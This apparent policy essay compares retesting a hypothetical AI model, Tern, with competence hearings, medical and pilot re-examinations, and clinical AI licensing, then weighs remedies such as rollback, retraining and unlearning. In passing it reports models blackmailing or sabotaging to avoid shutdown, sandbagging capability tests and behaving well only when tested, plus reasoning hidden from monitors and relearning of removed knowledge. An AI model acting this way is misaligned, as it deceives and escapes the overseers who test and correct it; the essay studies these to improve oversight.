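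In *Cooper v. Oklahoma* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down Oklahoma's rule that defendants must prove their incompetence by clear and convincing evidence, because it let the state try people who were more likely than not incompetent. The justices reasoned that trying an incompetent defendant threatens the basic fairness of the trial, while wrongly finding a faking defendant incompetent causes the state expense and delay but can be corrected at a later hearing. They also noted that a higher standard of proof shifts the risk of error from one side to the other without reducing it.

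The same comparison is a reason not to set a demanding standard for restricting Tern. A regulator can lift a mistaken restriction, although the developer will have lost sales, whereas nobody can undo a serious intrusion.

Even the balance of probabilities could be too demanding if the regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, when a much smaller risk would justify withdrawing it. Suppose that Tern has a 3% chance of being dangerous and fails the 70% test from the earlier example, which raises the chance to about 18%. Withdrawal becomes worthwhile at 5%, but a regulator who had to show that Tern was more likely than not dangerous would lose. Shifting the burden to the developer would not help, because the developer could show that Tern was 82% likely to be safe.

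A better question is whether the safety justification still holds. If the test shows that Tern probably gives intruders real help, the regulator has met an ordinary standard of proof and does not need to predict how many attacks will follow.

English law calls competence to stand trial "fitness to plead". In *King v. Pritchard* (1836), as the justices recount in *Cooper*, the jury had to decide whether the prisoner was mute out of malice, whether he could plead, and whether he had enough intellect to follow the trial. None of these questions was about his ability to consult a lawyer, which is central to the American test. In *Queen v. Podola* (1959), the English judges adopted a burden of proof similar to California's, holding that when the defence raises the issue and the prosecution disputes it, the defence must prove its case on the balance of probabilities.

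### Protecting the defendant or protecting others

Competence rules protect the defendant from an unfair trial, while re-evaluation protects other people from the model. The constitutional part of *Cooper* therefore does not apply to re-evaluation. A defendant has a fundamental right not to stand trial while incompetent, but neither Tern nor its possible victims have a matching right to a test. A legislature would have to create the duty to re-evaluate as a matter of policy.

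Civil commitment is closer in purpose, because it allows a state to confine a mentally ill person who is dangerous. The state needs clear and convincing evidence to do so. That higher standard exists to protect a person's liberty, which weakens any argument by a developer that a regulator should need equally strong evidence to take a dangerous model off the market. In *Cooper*, the justices explained that heightened standards in civil cases protect interests "more substantial than mere loss of money", and a developer that cannot sell Tern mostly loses money.

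Competence also differs from safety, since a competent defendant may be extremely dangerous and an incompetent one harmless. A trial goes ahead if an examiner finds that the defendant has the necessary abilities. For a model like Tern, ability is the problem, because there is no longer a reason to release it if a tester finds that it can break into networks. A regulator that certified models as "competent" would invite people to confuse ability with safety.

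### Feigned incapacity and feigned good conduct

Courts have worried for centuries about defendants who pretend to be incapable. According to the *AAPL Practice Resource*, English courts once ordered jailers to pile weights on the chest of a prisoner who stubbornly refused to plead, until he answered or died. The justices in *Cooper* were less worried because they presumed that even a skilled faker can rarely keep up the pretence for long under professional care.

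A model that sandbags, deliberately underperforming on a capability test, is like a defendant who feigns incapacity. In tests of tendency, a model may instead behave well only for the test. An examiner looking only for feigned incapacity would miss this, so a re-evaluation has to check for both.

Long observation is also likely to be less effective with a model. A defendant who is pretending has to keep up the act day and night in hospital, in front of people who remember what he did yesterday. A model does not get tired, and testers usually start each trial afresh, so it has no earlier answers to contradict.

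Another method transfers better to AI models. Psychiatrists compare what a defendant tells them with collateral data, such as police reports, medical records and relatives' accounts. In Drope's case, some of the most important evidence came from his wife, who had seen how he behaved at home. The equivalent for Tern would be records of real use and customer reports, which show what the model did when there were fewer signs of a test.

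## Re-examining doctors, pilots and clinical AI

A medical board can make a doctor take a new examination years after the first if it has good reason to think patients are at risk. Aviation regulators and employers have similar powers over pilots and employees. Unlike competence hearings, these fitness procedures exist mainly to protect other people, so they are closer in purpose to re-evaluating Tern. Since 2025, health policy researchers have proposed licensing clinical AI, meaning AI that helps diagnose or treat patients, much as doctors are licensed.

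### California's competency examination

In May 1986, the executive director of California's medical board petitioned for an order requiring a physician, John Phillip Smith, to take a competency examination. The petition described five heart patients whom Smith had allegedly treated improperly, and two cardiologists who reviewed the cases supported the petition. Smith objected in writing and asked for a hearing, but the board ordered the examination without one.

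Smith sued and lost. The California Court of Appeal held in *Smith v. Board of Medical Quality Assurance* (1988) that the board was only investigating him. If the board later accused him of incompetence, he would get a full hearing, with a lawyer and the right to cross-examine witnesses. By the same reasoning, a regulator could order a test of Tern after reading the developer's written objections, and hold a full hearing only when deciding whether to withdraw the model.

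The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 2292* requires the board to have "reasonable cause to believe" that a doctor cannot practise with reasonable skill and safety. Reasonable cause can come from a single incident of gross negligence, a pattern of inappropriate prescribing, a pattern of substandard care, or an act of incompetence or negligence that causes death or serious injury. A medical expert must review the case first. The petition must set out all the facts and conclusions behind it, and the doctor has 30 days to reply.

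All four grounds concern a doctor's past conduct. An AI rule that copied them would not cover Tern, because the evidence against it comes from an experiment. Medical boards rarely get experimental evidence about a doctor, but researchers can experiment on a model before anyone is hurt. The written petition is more worth copying than the list of grounds, though 30 days is too long to wait for a reply in an urgent case like Tern's.

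Three physicians conduct the oral examination under California's *Business and Professions Code section 2293*. They ask about the doctor's specialty or the suspected deficiency, and the doctor fails if two of them give a failing grade. The board can then charge the doctor with incompetence, and the doctor may lose their licence. A doctor who fails can get a second examination by showing that the first was unfair or that an examiner was biased.

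A pass counts as evidence of current competence unless someone rebuts it, but only in the area the examination covered. A clean result for Tern should have the same limited effect. It would resolve the concern in the September report but show nothing about biology, and better agent software could raise that concern again in December.

A doctor who refuses the examination can be disciplined for the refusal itself, because it counts as unprofessional conduct. An AI rule needs a similar provision, but it must also cover a developer that technically complies while giving testers a weak version of the model or too few tokens.

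### Britain's performance assessments

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in Britain, says it can open an investigation on any of six legal grounds, including deficient professional performance. During the investigation, it can direct the doctor to have a performance assessment. Repeated clinical errors, poor prescribing and record keeping that endangers patients may lead to an assessment, according to *GMC Investigations*, a law firm's guide from GMC Hearings.

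The assessors judge the doctor's current performance and do not investigate the original complaint, according to the GMC's *Assessing a doctor's performance*. A broad assessment can find problems that nobody complained about, but it is slow. The GMC aims to give the doctor's employer six to eight weeks' notice of a visit, and the report usually takes another six to eight weeks. At that pace, the results for Tern would arrive in December or January. Unlike a doctor with several complaints, Tern is under suspicion for only one ability, so a narrower and faster test makes more sense.

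The GMC's choice of evidence is more useful for AI. The GMC's *What will your performance assessment consist of?* distinguishes tests of competence from peer review of the doctor's actual work. A typical practical test has 12 short scenarios with actors, models or equipment, and most written tests have 90 to 120 questions. For peer review, the assessors may watch the doctor at work, interview colleagues and read patient records, typically about 50 for a general practitioner. They then usually question the doctor about 12 of the cases.

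Doctors can do well in a practical test by being on their best behaviour, but they wrote most of their patient records before they knew that an assessor would read them. The records also cover more cases. If a doctor makes a certain mistake with one patient in 20, and assessors always recognise it, there is a 54% chance that it never appears in 12 test scenarios, but only an 8% chance that it never appears in 50 records. Records of real use have the same two advantages for assessing an AI model, and a developer can search millions of them.

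Southgate, Cox and colleagues, in *The general medical council's performance procedures*, describe a peer review team of three trained assessors, two from the doctor's specialty and one who is not a doctor. A companion article with the same main title, *The General Medical Council's performance procedures* (2001), reports that the tests separated doctors under suspicion from a reference group well. Seven (26%) of the 27 doctors under suspicion turned out not to be deficient, though with so few doctors, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 45%.

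That is far below the figure given by the Missouri judge in Drope's case, who thought almost 75% of examined defendants were competent. The GMC wasted few assessments, but a similar record for dangerous AI models would suggest that the regulator was waiting too long, because on the earlier figures a test is worthwhile long before danger becomes likely.

According to the GMC's *How will the doctor be assessed?*, the team may recommend supervision, training or, in extreme cases, preventing the doctor from working after the assessment. The GMC then makes the final decision using all the available information.

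### Restrictions before the result

Because a doctor may be dangerous while still under investigation, the GMC can ask an interim orders tribunal at any point to restrict the doctor's practice. According to the GMC's *Interim orders tribunals*, the restriction can last up to 18 months and must be reviewed at least every six months, and only the High Court can extend it. The UK Parliament's *Medical Act 1983* requires the tribunal to be satisfied that an order is necessary to protect the public or is otherwise in the public interest. The tribunal does not decide whether the allegations are true, according to guidance quoted in The National Archives' *Sheela Jogula Ramaswamy v General Medical Council*.

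The California Legislature's *Section 11529* (2019) lets an administrative law judge suspend a doctor, require supervision or limit prescribing before the medical board's case is decided. The board must show that the doctor has broken or is about to break the rules of practice, or cannot practise safely because of a mental or physical condition, and that letting the doctor continue would endanger the public. The judge must also find that the board has a reasonable probability of winning the case and that the likely injury to the public outweighs the likely injury to the doctor.

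A doctor normally gets 15 days' notice of the hearing. If serious injury would happen before then, the judge can issue the order immediately and hold the hearing within 20 days. The order lapses if the board does not file charges within 30 days after the parties finish presenting their arguments.

On the earlier figures, weighing injuries in this way would favour restricting Tern during a test. Suppose there is a 3% chance that Tern is dangerous, and that a tenth of the harm of 1,000 would happen during the test. The expected harm during the test is then 3. Limiting Tern's intrusion features until the test ends might prevent 60% of that expected harm, or 1.8, and cause a loss of 1.

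But a regulator with a 3% chance of being right could not show a reasonable probability of winning a case that Tern was dangerous. California's requirement suits a long suspension, which can end a doctor's career. The British question of whether a restriction is necessary to protect the public is more suitable for one lasting a few weeks. The 18-month limit is far too long for Tern, though, since the test might take only 20 business days.

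### Pilots and employees

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can re-examine an American pilot at any time under section 44709 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, but it must first give the pilot a reasonable basis for doing so. The National Transportation Safety Board, which hears pilots' appeals, asks whether the FAA had reasonable grounds to question the pilot's competence, and does not require proof that the pilot is incompetent. If a pilot lands with the wheels up, for example, the FAA can ask for a re-examination before anyone has ruled out a mechanical fault.

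This procedure comes closest to what Tern needs. A single event can be enough to prompt a re-examination, the pilot has to demonstrate the skill in doubt, and the FAA does not have to establish the cause first. The request alone does not ground the pilot, but the FAA can suspend the certificate of a pilot who refuses.

American employers face a stricter rule. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, they can require a current employee to have a medical examination only if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The employer generally needs a reasonable belief, based on objective evidence, that a medical condition will impair the employee's ability to do essential parts of the job or make the employee a direct threat to safety. Two fainting episodes at the controls would probably justify examining a crane operator, but a colleague's remark that the operator looks ill would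 not.

The rule protects employees from prejudice and from needless questions about their health. An AI developer has no comparable interest in avoiding a test of its product, so it should get less protection. Requiring objective evidence would still help protect developers against baseless reports from rivals.

| Procedure | Trigger | Examiner | Restriction before the result | Possible outcome |
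|---|---|---|---|---|
| California medical board | Reasonable cause, shown by one of four kinds of poor practice | Three physicians | Separate order from an administrative law judge | Charge of incompetence and loss of licence |
| GMC | Concern about performance | Two doctors and a lay assessor in peer review | Tribunal order for up to 18 months | Supervision, training or a ban on working |
| FAA | Reasonable basis for questioning competence | FAA inspector | None, unless the FAA suspends the certificate | Pilot keeps, or loses, the certificate |
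| US employer | Reasonable belief based on objective evidence | Health professional | Often leave from work | Return to work, adjusted duties or dismissal |

### Proposals to license clinical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues, 2025) argues that this process does not suit generative models, which can work across many areas of medicine, and proposes licensing clinical AI instead. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, explains that an AI system would pass the equivalent of national board examinations, then work under supervision in an accredited health system, as a newly qualified doctor does in a residency. Its licence would list the tasks it may do, the patients it may serve and how independently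 it may work.

The system would retake updated benchmarks every year. Separately, digital licensing boards would handle complaints, and could require a fix, put the system on probation, or suspend or revoke its licence. Penn LDI's outline does not give boards the power to order a new examination, but a board could hardly judge a serious complaint, or check a fix, without one.

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal "a clever thought experiment" in an accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They like the prospect of continuous evaluation, but expect that a central regulator would still have to assess each model's potential for harm before deployment. They doubt that anyone has settled who would be liable for a model's mistakes, and they are unsure whether licensing boards could develop enough expertise in AI. They don't suggest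 a timetable for retesting or a standard of evidence for doing it early.

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published a more specific version in April 2026, for AI that can act without a clinician's supervision. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gives the example of a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The AI would first have to match the median score of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and pass any relevant specialty examinations. It would then see a set number of patients while human clinicians reviewed its cases. After that, it might get a licence to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician.

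The licence would last one or two years. Between renewals, Bergman and colleagues would rely on monitoring, and Bergman wants health systems to set up ways to report harmful events. Patel and Blumenthal have a similar idea, modelled on the "lifelong professional oversight" of doctors, according to RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI*.

The FDA drew on this work in an August 18, 2026 discussion paper. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes how a device would first take standard tests of its clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour, communication and performance across different groups. Its manufacturer might then try it on past cases, or run it alongside real care without letting it affect patients. For some devices, the passing standard might be a median clinician's performance.

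*FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) reports that the FDA is considering three kinds of checks after a device is approved, namely periodic reruns of the benchmarks, clinicians' review of samples of the device's work, and monitoring for a decline in performance. The reruns are scheduled retests, while the other two could supply evidence for an unscheduled one. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that American quality rules for devices currently require new verification after a design change. Unscheduled retests would fill a gap in these rules, because a generative device can get worse without a design change, for instance when the patients it serves change.

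The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for better monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) strongly supports this, arguing that a study before approval captures only one version of the product. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies win FDA approval, and whose clients would save money. Its argument is still reasonable, but only if monitoring leads to action. Patients would bear the extra risk, so the FDA would need to define in advance which findings require a new test or a restriction. Lenz notes that the agency has been reluctant to make this exchange in practice.

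None of this is binding yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is not even draft guidance and does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do these things. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that a formal policy could take months or years.

Britain may authorise medical AI in stages. In September 2026, a national commission set up by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) recommended that new medical AI start with the equivalent of a learner driver's L-plates. Health services would use it under close supervision and tight limits until it was shown to be safe enough for fuller authorisation, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The commission also wants continuous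 monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that manufacturers would get a process for reporting declining performance and could face fines for breaking the rules. The government has promised to respond.

| Proposal | Testing on schedule | Response to new concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | Updated benchmarks every year | Licensing boards act on complaints |
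| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | Licence renewal every one or two years | Monitoring and reports of harmful events |
| FDA discussion paper | Periodic reruns of benchmarks | Clinicians' reviews and monitoring for decline |
| UK commission | Evidence of safety before fuller authorisation | Continuous monitoring, reports of decline and enforcement |

The American proposals are more definite about scheduled tests than about how to respond to a worrying report between tests. California's law on doctors is less definite about scheduled tests but specifies exactly what can lead to an examination. A licensing scheme for AI could combine the two approaches by keeping the annual test and adding a written petition, a short deadline for replying and a power to order a new examination.

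### Where a model differs from a licensed professional

A licence works best when the job has clear limits. An examiner knows roughly what a heart surgeon or an airline pilot has to do, and so can a tester of an AI that only takes medical histories. Tern writes code, answers questions and runs other companies' products, so there is no single job to examine it for. The FDA avoids this problem by evaluating the finished device and "not the foundation model standing alone", in a passage that Innolitics quotes. (A foundation model is a general model, like Tern, that other products build on.)

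That makes sense for medicine, where most of the danger comes from a product doing its intended job badly. In Bergman's words, "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer". ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) likewise argues that asking whether a model is safe is not enough, because safety depends on who uses it, where and for what purpose. Tern's danger comes instead from people who ignore its intended job. A licence that allowed Tern to write software but not to break into networks would not stop an intruder. Licensing could therefore help with a medical product built on Tern, but Tern itself would still need re-evaluation.

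Examination scores also mean less for a model than for a person. A person who passes a medical examination has usually spent years with patients and has many abilities the examination does not measure. An early version of ChatGPT got a passing score on the American examination in 2023, but putting it in charge of a clinic would not have been sensible. Some models may have seen public test questions during training, which the FDA paper recognises as a problem. Bergman also cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital prediction tool, to show that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results with a hospital's own patients.

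However, testers can examine a model far more thoroughly than they can a doctor. The GMC can put a doctor through about 12 scenarios, while a model can do thousands, including many slight variations of the same one. This helps most when the developer wants a high score, as a medical AI company would. Tern's developer hopes for a low score on an intrusion test, so testers cannot rely on the developer to bring out the model's best performance.

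Doctors' skills usually change slowly, so periodic examinations are reasonable for them, but a model can change overnight. If the model behind a medical product changes every month, an annual examination covers only one version in 12. Innolitics has suggested rerunning a test every night to catch unannounced changes by a supplier. That would quickly show a decline on familiar tasks, but it would not help with Tern, which has not changed.

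A regulator also cannot rely on the size or type of an update alone to decide whether a new test is needed. The MHRA reached this conclusion in a trial programme with real medical AI products, according to BioSpace's *The Regulation Of New Medical Tech Is Becoming A Lifelong Process*. The importance of a change depends partly on what the product does, who uses it and how closely people supervise it.

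A medical board that doubts a doctor's competence can send a re-examination order to that doctor. With medical AI, it is less clear who should receive the order. One company may have built the foundation model, another adapted it, and a third added tools, while only the hospital may see the patients. The FDA would hold the device's manufacturer responsible for evaluating it, but a supplier could change the underlying model without the manufacturer's knowledge. The agency asks how manufacturers could detect such changes, for example through contracts. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential information about their models, though it acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose" it. A re-examination order should go to the manufacturer, but the law should also require the model's developer to supply both the old and new versions for comparison.

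Suspending a model can also affect many more people than suspending a doctor. If hundreds of clinics use the same AI, one order would stop it in all of them, including rural clinics with nobody to take over. But the same fault could be harming patients in all of those clinics, so leaving the AI in use is not obviously safer. A regulator could require a clinician to approve each recommendation until the test results arrive, just as the GMC's assessors can recommend supervision for a doctor. However, the MHRA's trial programme found that people tend to check a system less carefully once it has proved reliable, and Bergman's rural clinic may have no clinician on site to approve anything.

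## Whether a model can be restored to competence

A regulator that restricts or suspends Tern has to decide what would end the restriction. American judges face a similar decision after finding a defendant incompetent. They order restoration, which is treatment meant to make the defendant competent. If it works, the same person returns to the same case.

Developers can bring back an exact earlier copy of an AI model, which no hospital can do for a patient. But if they repair the model by training it further, the result is a different model, and the old test results may no longer apply to it.

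### Treatment with a time limit

Under section 4241 of the U.S. Code, an incompetent defendant first goes to a hospital for up to four months to determine whether there is a substantial probability that he will become competent in the foreseeable future. The hospital can keep him longer for treatment only if he will probably recover within a further reasonable period. If its director believes that he has recovered, the judge holds a new hearing and sets a trial date only after finding that he has more likely than not recovered.

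A court must initially commit a defendant found incompetent to stand trial, even when the outlook is poor. Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit Upholds Mandatory Commitment for Defendant Found Incompetent to Stand Trial* describes the case of Brennan, whom the court had to commit even though his examiner thought his condition was unlikely to improve significantly.

The time limits go back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jackson v. Indiana* (1972). Indiana had charged Theon Jackson, a 27-year-old deaf man, with two robberies totaling nine dollars. He could not speak, read or write, and had the mental level of a preschool child. The trial judge committed him until he became "sane", although the doctors doubted that he ever would. When the Court ruled, he had been confined for three and a half years without a trial.

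In *Jackson v. Indiana*, the Supreme Court held that a state may confine a defendant solely because he is incompetent to stand trial only for as long as it reasonably needs to determine whether he is likely to recover. If recovery is unlikely, the state must release him or begin ordinary civil commitment proceedings. Even if he is likely to recover, his progress must justify keeping him. The Court declined to set a limit in months, and *Forty Years After Jackson v. Indiana* still found too little evidence on how long it should take to judge whether a defendant can recover.

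The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sell v. United States* (2003) limited the treatment itself. Charles Sell was a former dentist whom prosecutors had charged with fraud and later with attempted murder. A magistrate found him competent in 1997 and incompetent in 1999, and he refused antipsychotic drugs. The justices held that the government may medicate a defendant by force, solely to make him competent, only under four conditions:

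1. Important government interests are at stake, such as trying a serious crime.
2. The drugs are substantially likely to make the defendant competent, and substantially unlikely to have side effects that significantly interfere with his ability to help his lawyer.
3. Less intrusive treatments are unlikely to work about as well.
4. The drugs are medically appropriate for him.

The justices thought such cases might be rare. They set aside the order to medicate Sell, partly because the medical experts had focused on whether he was dangerous and had not examined how the drugs might affect his trial. A sedated defendant may cause no trouble in court but be unable to react to what a witness says.

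The second condition in *Sell* is useful for Tern because a treatment can remove the visible symptom while damaging what it was supposed to restore. Corrective training can undermine a safety test in a similar way.

The other is the requirement of progress in *Jackson*, although the time limit there protected the man in confinement and here it has to protect different people. If Tern is off the market, its developer loses money every week and will hurry without a deadline. If Tern stays on sale under temporary restrictions, the developer benefits from delay while other people carry the risk. In that case, the regulator should set a short deadline and extend it only if the developer can show that the repair is working. The regulator also doesn't need to copy the compulsory first stay in hospital, so it can go straight to withdrawal if a repair looks hopeless.

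### Putting back an earlier version

The best argument that a developer can restore a model is that weights are stored numbers, so one that has kept the old weights can run exactly the earlier model. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o this way, but nobody could give Sell back the mind he had in 1997. If a rollback works, it is better than restoring a patient in a hospital, because nobody has to estimate whether the model has recovered.

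Rolling back to the previous version works when the update caused the problem. Testers can check this by running both versions on the same tasks with the same agent software. If the old version solves 1 of 200 intrusion tasks and the new one solves 30, rolling back will remove most of the new ability. The developer also has to restore the old filters, tools and token limits, or show that the newer ones are at least as safe, because the old weights may behave differently in a new set-up.

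Rolling back to an earlier version doesn't help with Tern, because Tern has not changed since March and the September report casts doubt on the original assessment of that same version. The developer could offer customers Tern's predecessor instead. But if the predecessor was tested with equally ordinary agent software, its good result has the same weakness as Tern's, and it would first need a test with the outside group's software. It may also have faults that the developer corrected in Tern, such as vulnerability to certain jailbreaks.

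If the weights are public, rollback changes only what the developer itself offers.

### Training the fault away

A developer can also train the model further, for example by showing it thousands of intrusion requests and rewarding it for refusing. This mainly changes what the model tends to do. Tern might still be able to break into networks if someone found a prompt that got around the refusals, so the developer could no longer justify releasing it by saying that it lacked the ability. The developer would have to argue instead that Tern reliably refuses.

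The most detailed recent evidence on whether such training addresses the cause of bad behaviour comes from Anthropic. Some of its older models would blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to correct this. Its main measure was how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, averaged over the three kinds of scenario.

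| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining almost the same temptation reduced the model's rate of misbehaviour by only a third. Examples that also gave good reasons worked much better.

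Training on scenarios like the test reduced misbehaviour in the test but not in a separate automated audit. Training on the 3 million tokens of advice, which looked very different from the test, produced the best overall result in an older version of that audit. Anthropic had used the test-like scenarios to train a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

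Kutasov and colleagues think the cause was a gap in the original safety training. Nearly all of it consisted of chats, so when the model had tools and a task of its own, it fell back on what it had learned about AIs from ordinary text, including science fiction. They tried to correct that too, by training a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude (its statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs. In this separate experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, so the improvement must have carried over from other situations. But a model that still blackmails people at that rate has not been restored to competence in any useful sense.

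Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere. In the earlier example, Tern had about an 18% chance of being dangerous after it failed a test that catches 70% of dangerous models. Suppose the developer then trains Tern to refuse intrusion requests, and this has an even chance of removing the danger. The chance that Tern is dangerous falls to about 9%. A clean result from a new test that also catches 70% of dangerous models lowers it to about 3%, below the 5% at which withdrawal becomes worthwhile. But if the training examples resembled the new test so closely that it now catches only 20%, a clean result leaves the chance at about 8%, and the developer should still withdraw Tern.

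Later results are more encouraging. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked without human direction to correct 10 kinds of failure in other models, including violations of privacy. It searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and tested them. For all 10, it found corrections that improved scores on the target benchmarks without making the models less capable. Developers can therefore make this kind of repair cheaply and often.

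But Claude was trying to improve scores on these same benchmarks, and Anthropic describes such evaluations as only proxies for real misbehaviour. Anthropic also did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through a later round of training, though that round was itself meant to make the model harmless. A commercial model would also get months of training in coding and other skills, which is a harder test.

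Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an informed judgement, since his team studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, but not a measured rate. It is compatible with the August results, because a correction can work on every benchmark it targeted without changing the model's behaviour more broadly.

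Checking whether a repair worked may also become harder. Testers often read a model's written reasoning to see why it behaved well. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A regulator that accepts a corrected model because its reasoning looks sound is therefore relying on a method that is becoming less useful.

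All of this concerns tendencies. It supports a practical rule for retesting any model that a developer has corrected by training. Someone who did not design the training should choose at least some of the new tests, and the developer should not see those tests beforehand.

### Removing what the model knows

If a model is dangerous because of something it can do, the developer could try to remove the knowledge behind that ability, a process called unlearning. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), most methods train the model on the material it is supposed to forget. One common technique, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting that material, which is the reverse of ordinary training.

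Knowledge removed from a model by unlearning often comes back. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, concludes that current methods tend to suppress knowledge without erasing it. In one study it covers, a small amount of further training on related but harmless text recovered what a model had supposedly forgotten. Other researchers recovered the knowledge with carefully constructed prompts alone, and found that larger models were more vulnerable to such attacks.

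*Rethinking Benign Relearning* points to syntax, the structure of sentences, as a hidden cause of these failures. If that is right, a developer could not prevent relearning just by keeping dangerous topics out of later training data, since harmless text with similar syntax might also restore what the model had lost.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers another explanation for why a little retraining can reverse unlearning. Existing methods mostly alter the dominant components of a model's internal representations (the patterns of numbers it computes as it reads), and changes to those components are easily reversed. Changes to the minor components are much harder to reverse. In experiments that included questions on dangerous biology and cybersecurity, a method that targets the minor components let the model recover significantly less of the removed knowledge than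 existing methods did, and kept the model useful for other tasks.

Unlearning is improving and may work in some cases. But answering questions about cybersecurity is different from breaking into a network. Tern may be good at intrusion because it is good at reading code, noticing errors and trying again, and its developer could hardly remove those skills without ruining it as a coding assistant. Unlearning seems better suited to removing narrow facts, such as the steps for making a particular toxin.

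A test of an unlearned model should include an attempt to retrain it, with a control. Suppose the developer removes dangerous knowledge from Tern, and its score on a test of that knowledge falls from 60% to 5%. Testers then train Tern on 100 related examples, and the score rises to 50%. If a similar model that never had the knowledge reaches only 10% after the same training, most of the knowledge was still in Tern. Without the control, testers could confuse recovering old knowledge with learning something new. Similarly, *SoK* says that attacks that feed the model optimised numbers in place of words cannot reliably show whether unlearning worked, because they act more like extra training.

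How much this matters depends on who can train the model. Anyone can retrain a model with public weights, so its developer should assume that someone will undo weak unlearning. If customers can only send prompts, suppression may be enough for a while, although the developer's own next update could accidentally restore the knowledge. The assessment of each update should therefore include the retraining test.

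Developers may eventually be able to plan for removing knowledge from a model. Anthropic has studied a way of training a model so that knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses sits in separate modules, which the developer can switch on or off. But the developer has to train the model this way from the start, so it is too late to use the method on Tern.

### Filters, limits and withdrawal

The other remedies do not change the weights. A filter that works well can stop most customers from using Tern for intrusion, but it can also stop working without anyone noticing, as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters showed. Filtering is also harder in cybersecurity because a company testing its own defences may send the same request as an intruder. The new evaluation should therefore measure how often skilled attackers get past the filter and how often it blocks legitimate work. It need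 not repeat every test of the underlying model, though those results no longer describe what customers get.

If the developer limits Tern's intrusion features to vetted customers, a malicious user who gains access could still do as much harm as before, so testers need to examine the vetting. For instance, they could apply under a false identity or check how quickly the developer would notice a stolen account.

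Such limits can be worthwhile before a test but inadequate after a bad result. In the earlier example, limits cost 10 and prevented 60% of the harm, while withdrawing Tern cost 50. Limits have a lower expected cost than withdrawal if the chance that Tern is dangerous is below 10%. After Tern fails the 70% test, that chance is about 18%, and the expected cost of limits is about 81. They would have to prevent about 78% of the harm to match withdrawal.

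Withdrawal is the most thorough remedy for a model that only the developer can run, and the EU's Code already provides for it, but the weights still exist afterwards. The developer's staff may go on using Tern, someone may steal the weights, and the developer may train a successor on Tern's outputs. Customers will also switch to something else. If that is the developer's next model, and the same team tested it with the same ordinary agent software, the withdrawal may achieve very little.

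| Remedy | What it changes | What may remain | What needs testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Weights return to an earlier version | Faults that version already had | The earlier version, in light of the new evidence |
| Further training | Weights, mainly to alter behaviour | The ability, and perhaps the cause of the behaviour | The new version, with tests its trainers have not seen |
| Unlearning | Weights, to remove knowledge | Traces that retraining can revive | The new version, including attempts to retrain it |
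| Filters | Which requests and answers get through | The ability | The filter, against skilled attackers |
| Access limits | Who can use the model | The ability, and misuse by approved or stolen accounts | The vetting and monitoring |
| Withdrawal | Whether customers can use the model | Internal use, stolen or public copies | Whatever replaces it |

### When it is still the same model

Antipsychotic drugs would have changed Sell's brain, but criminal law would still have had to treat him as the same defendant, because the charge concerned something he had allegedly done in the past. A safety justification, by contrast, is a prediction about how one particular version of a model will behave in one set-up. There is no harm in treating a repaired version as new, and the developer remains responsible for both versions.

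A failed model can sometimes return safely to the market. The claim that a model cannot be restored is correct only in the sense that a developer cannot fix a model and keep all its old test results.

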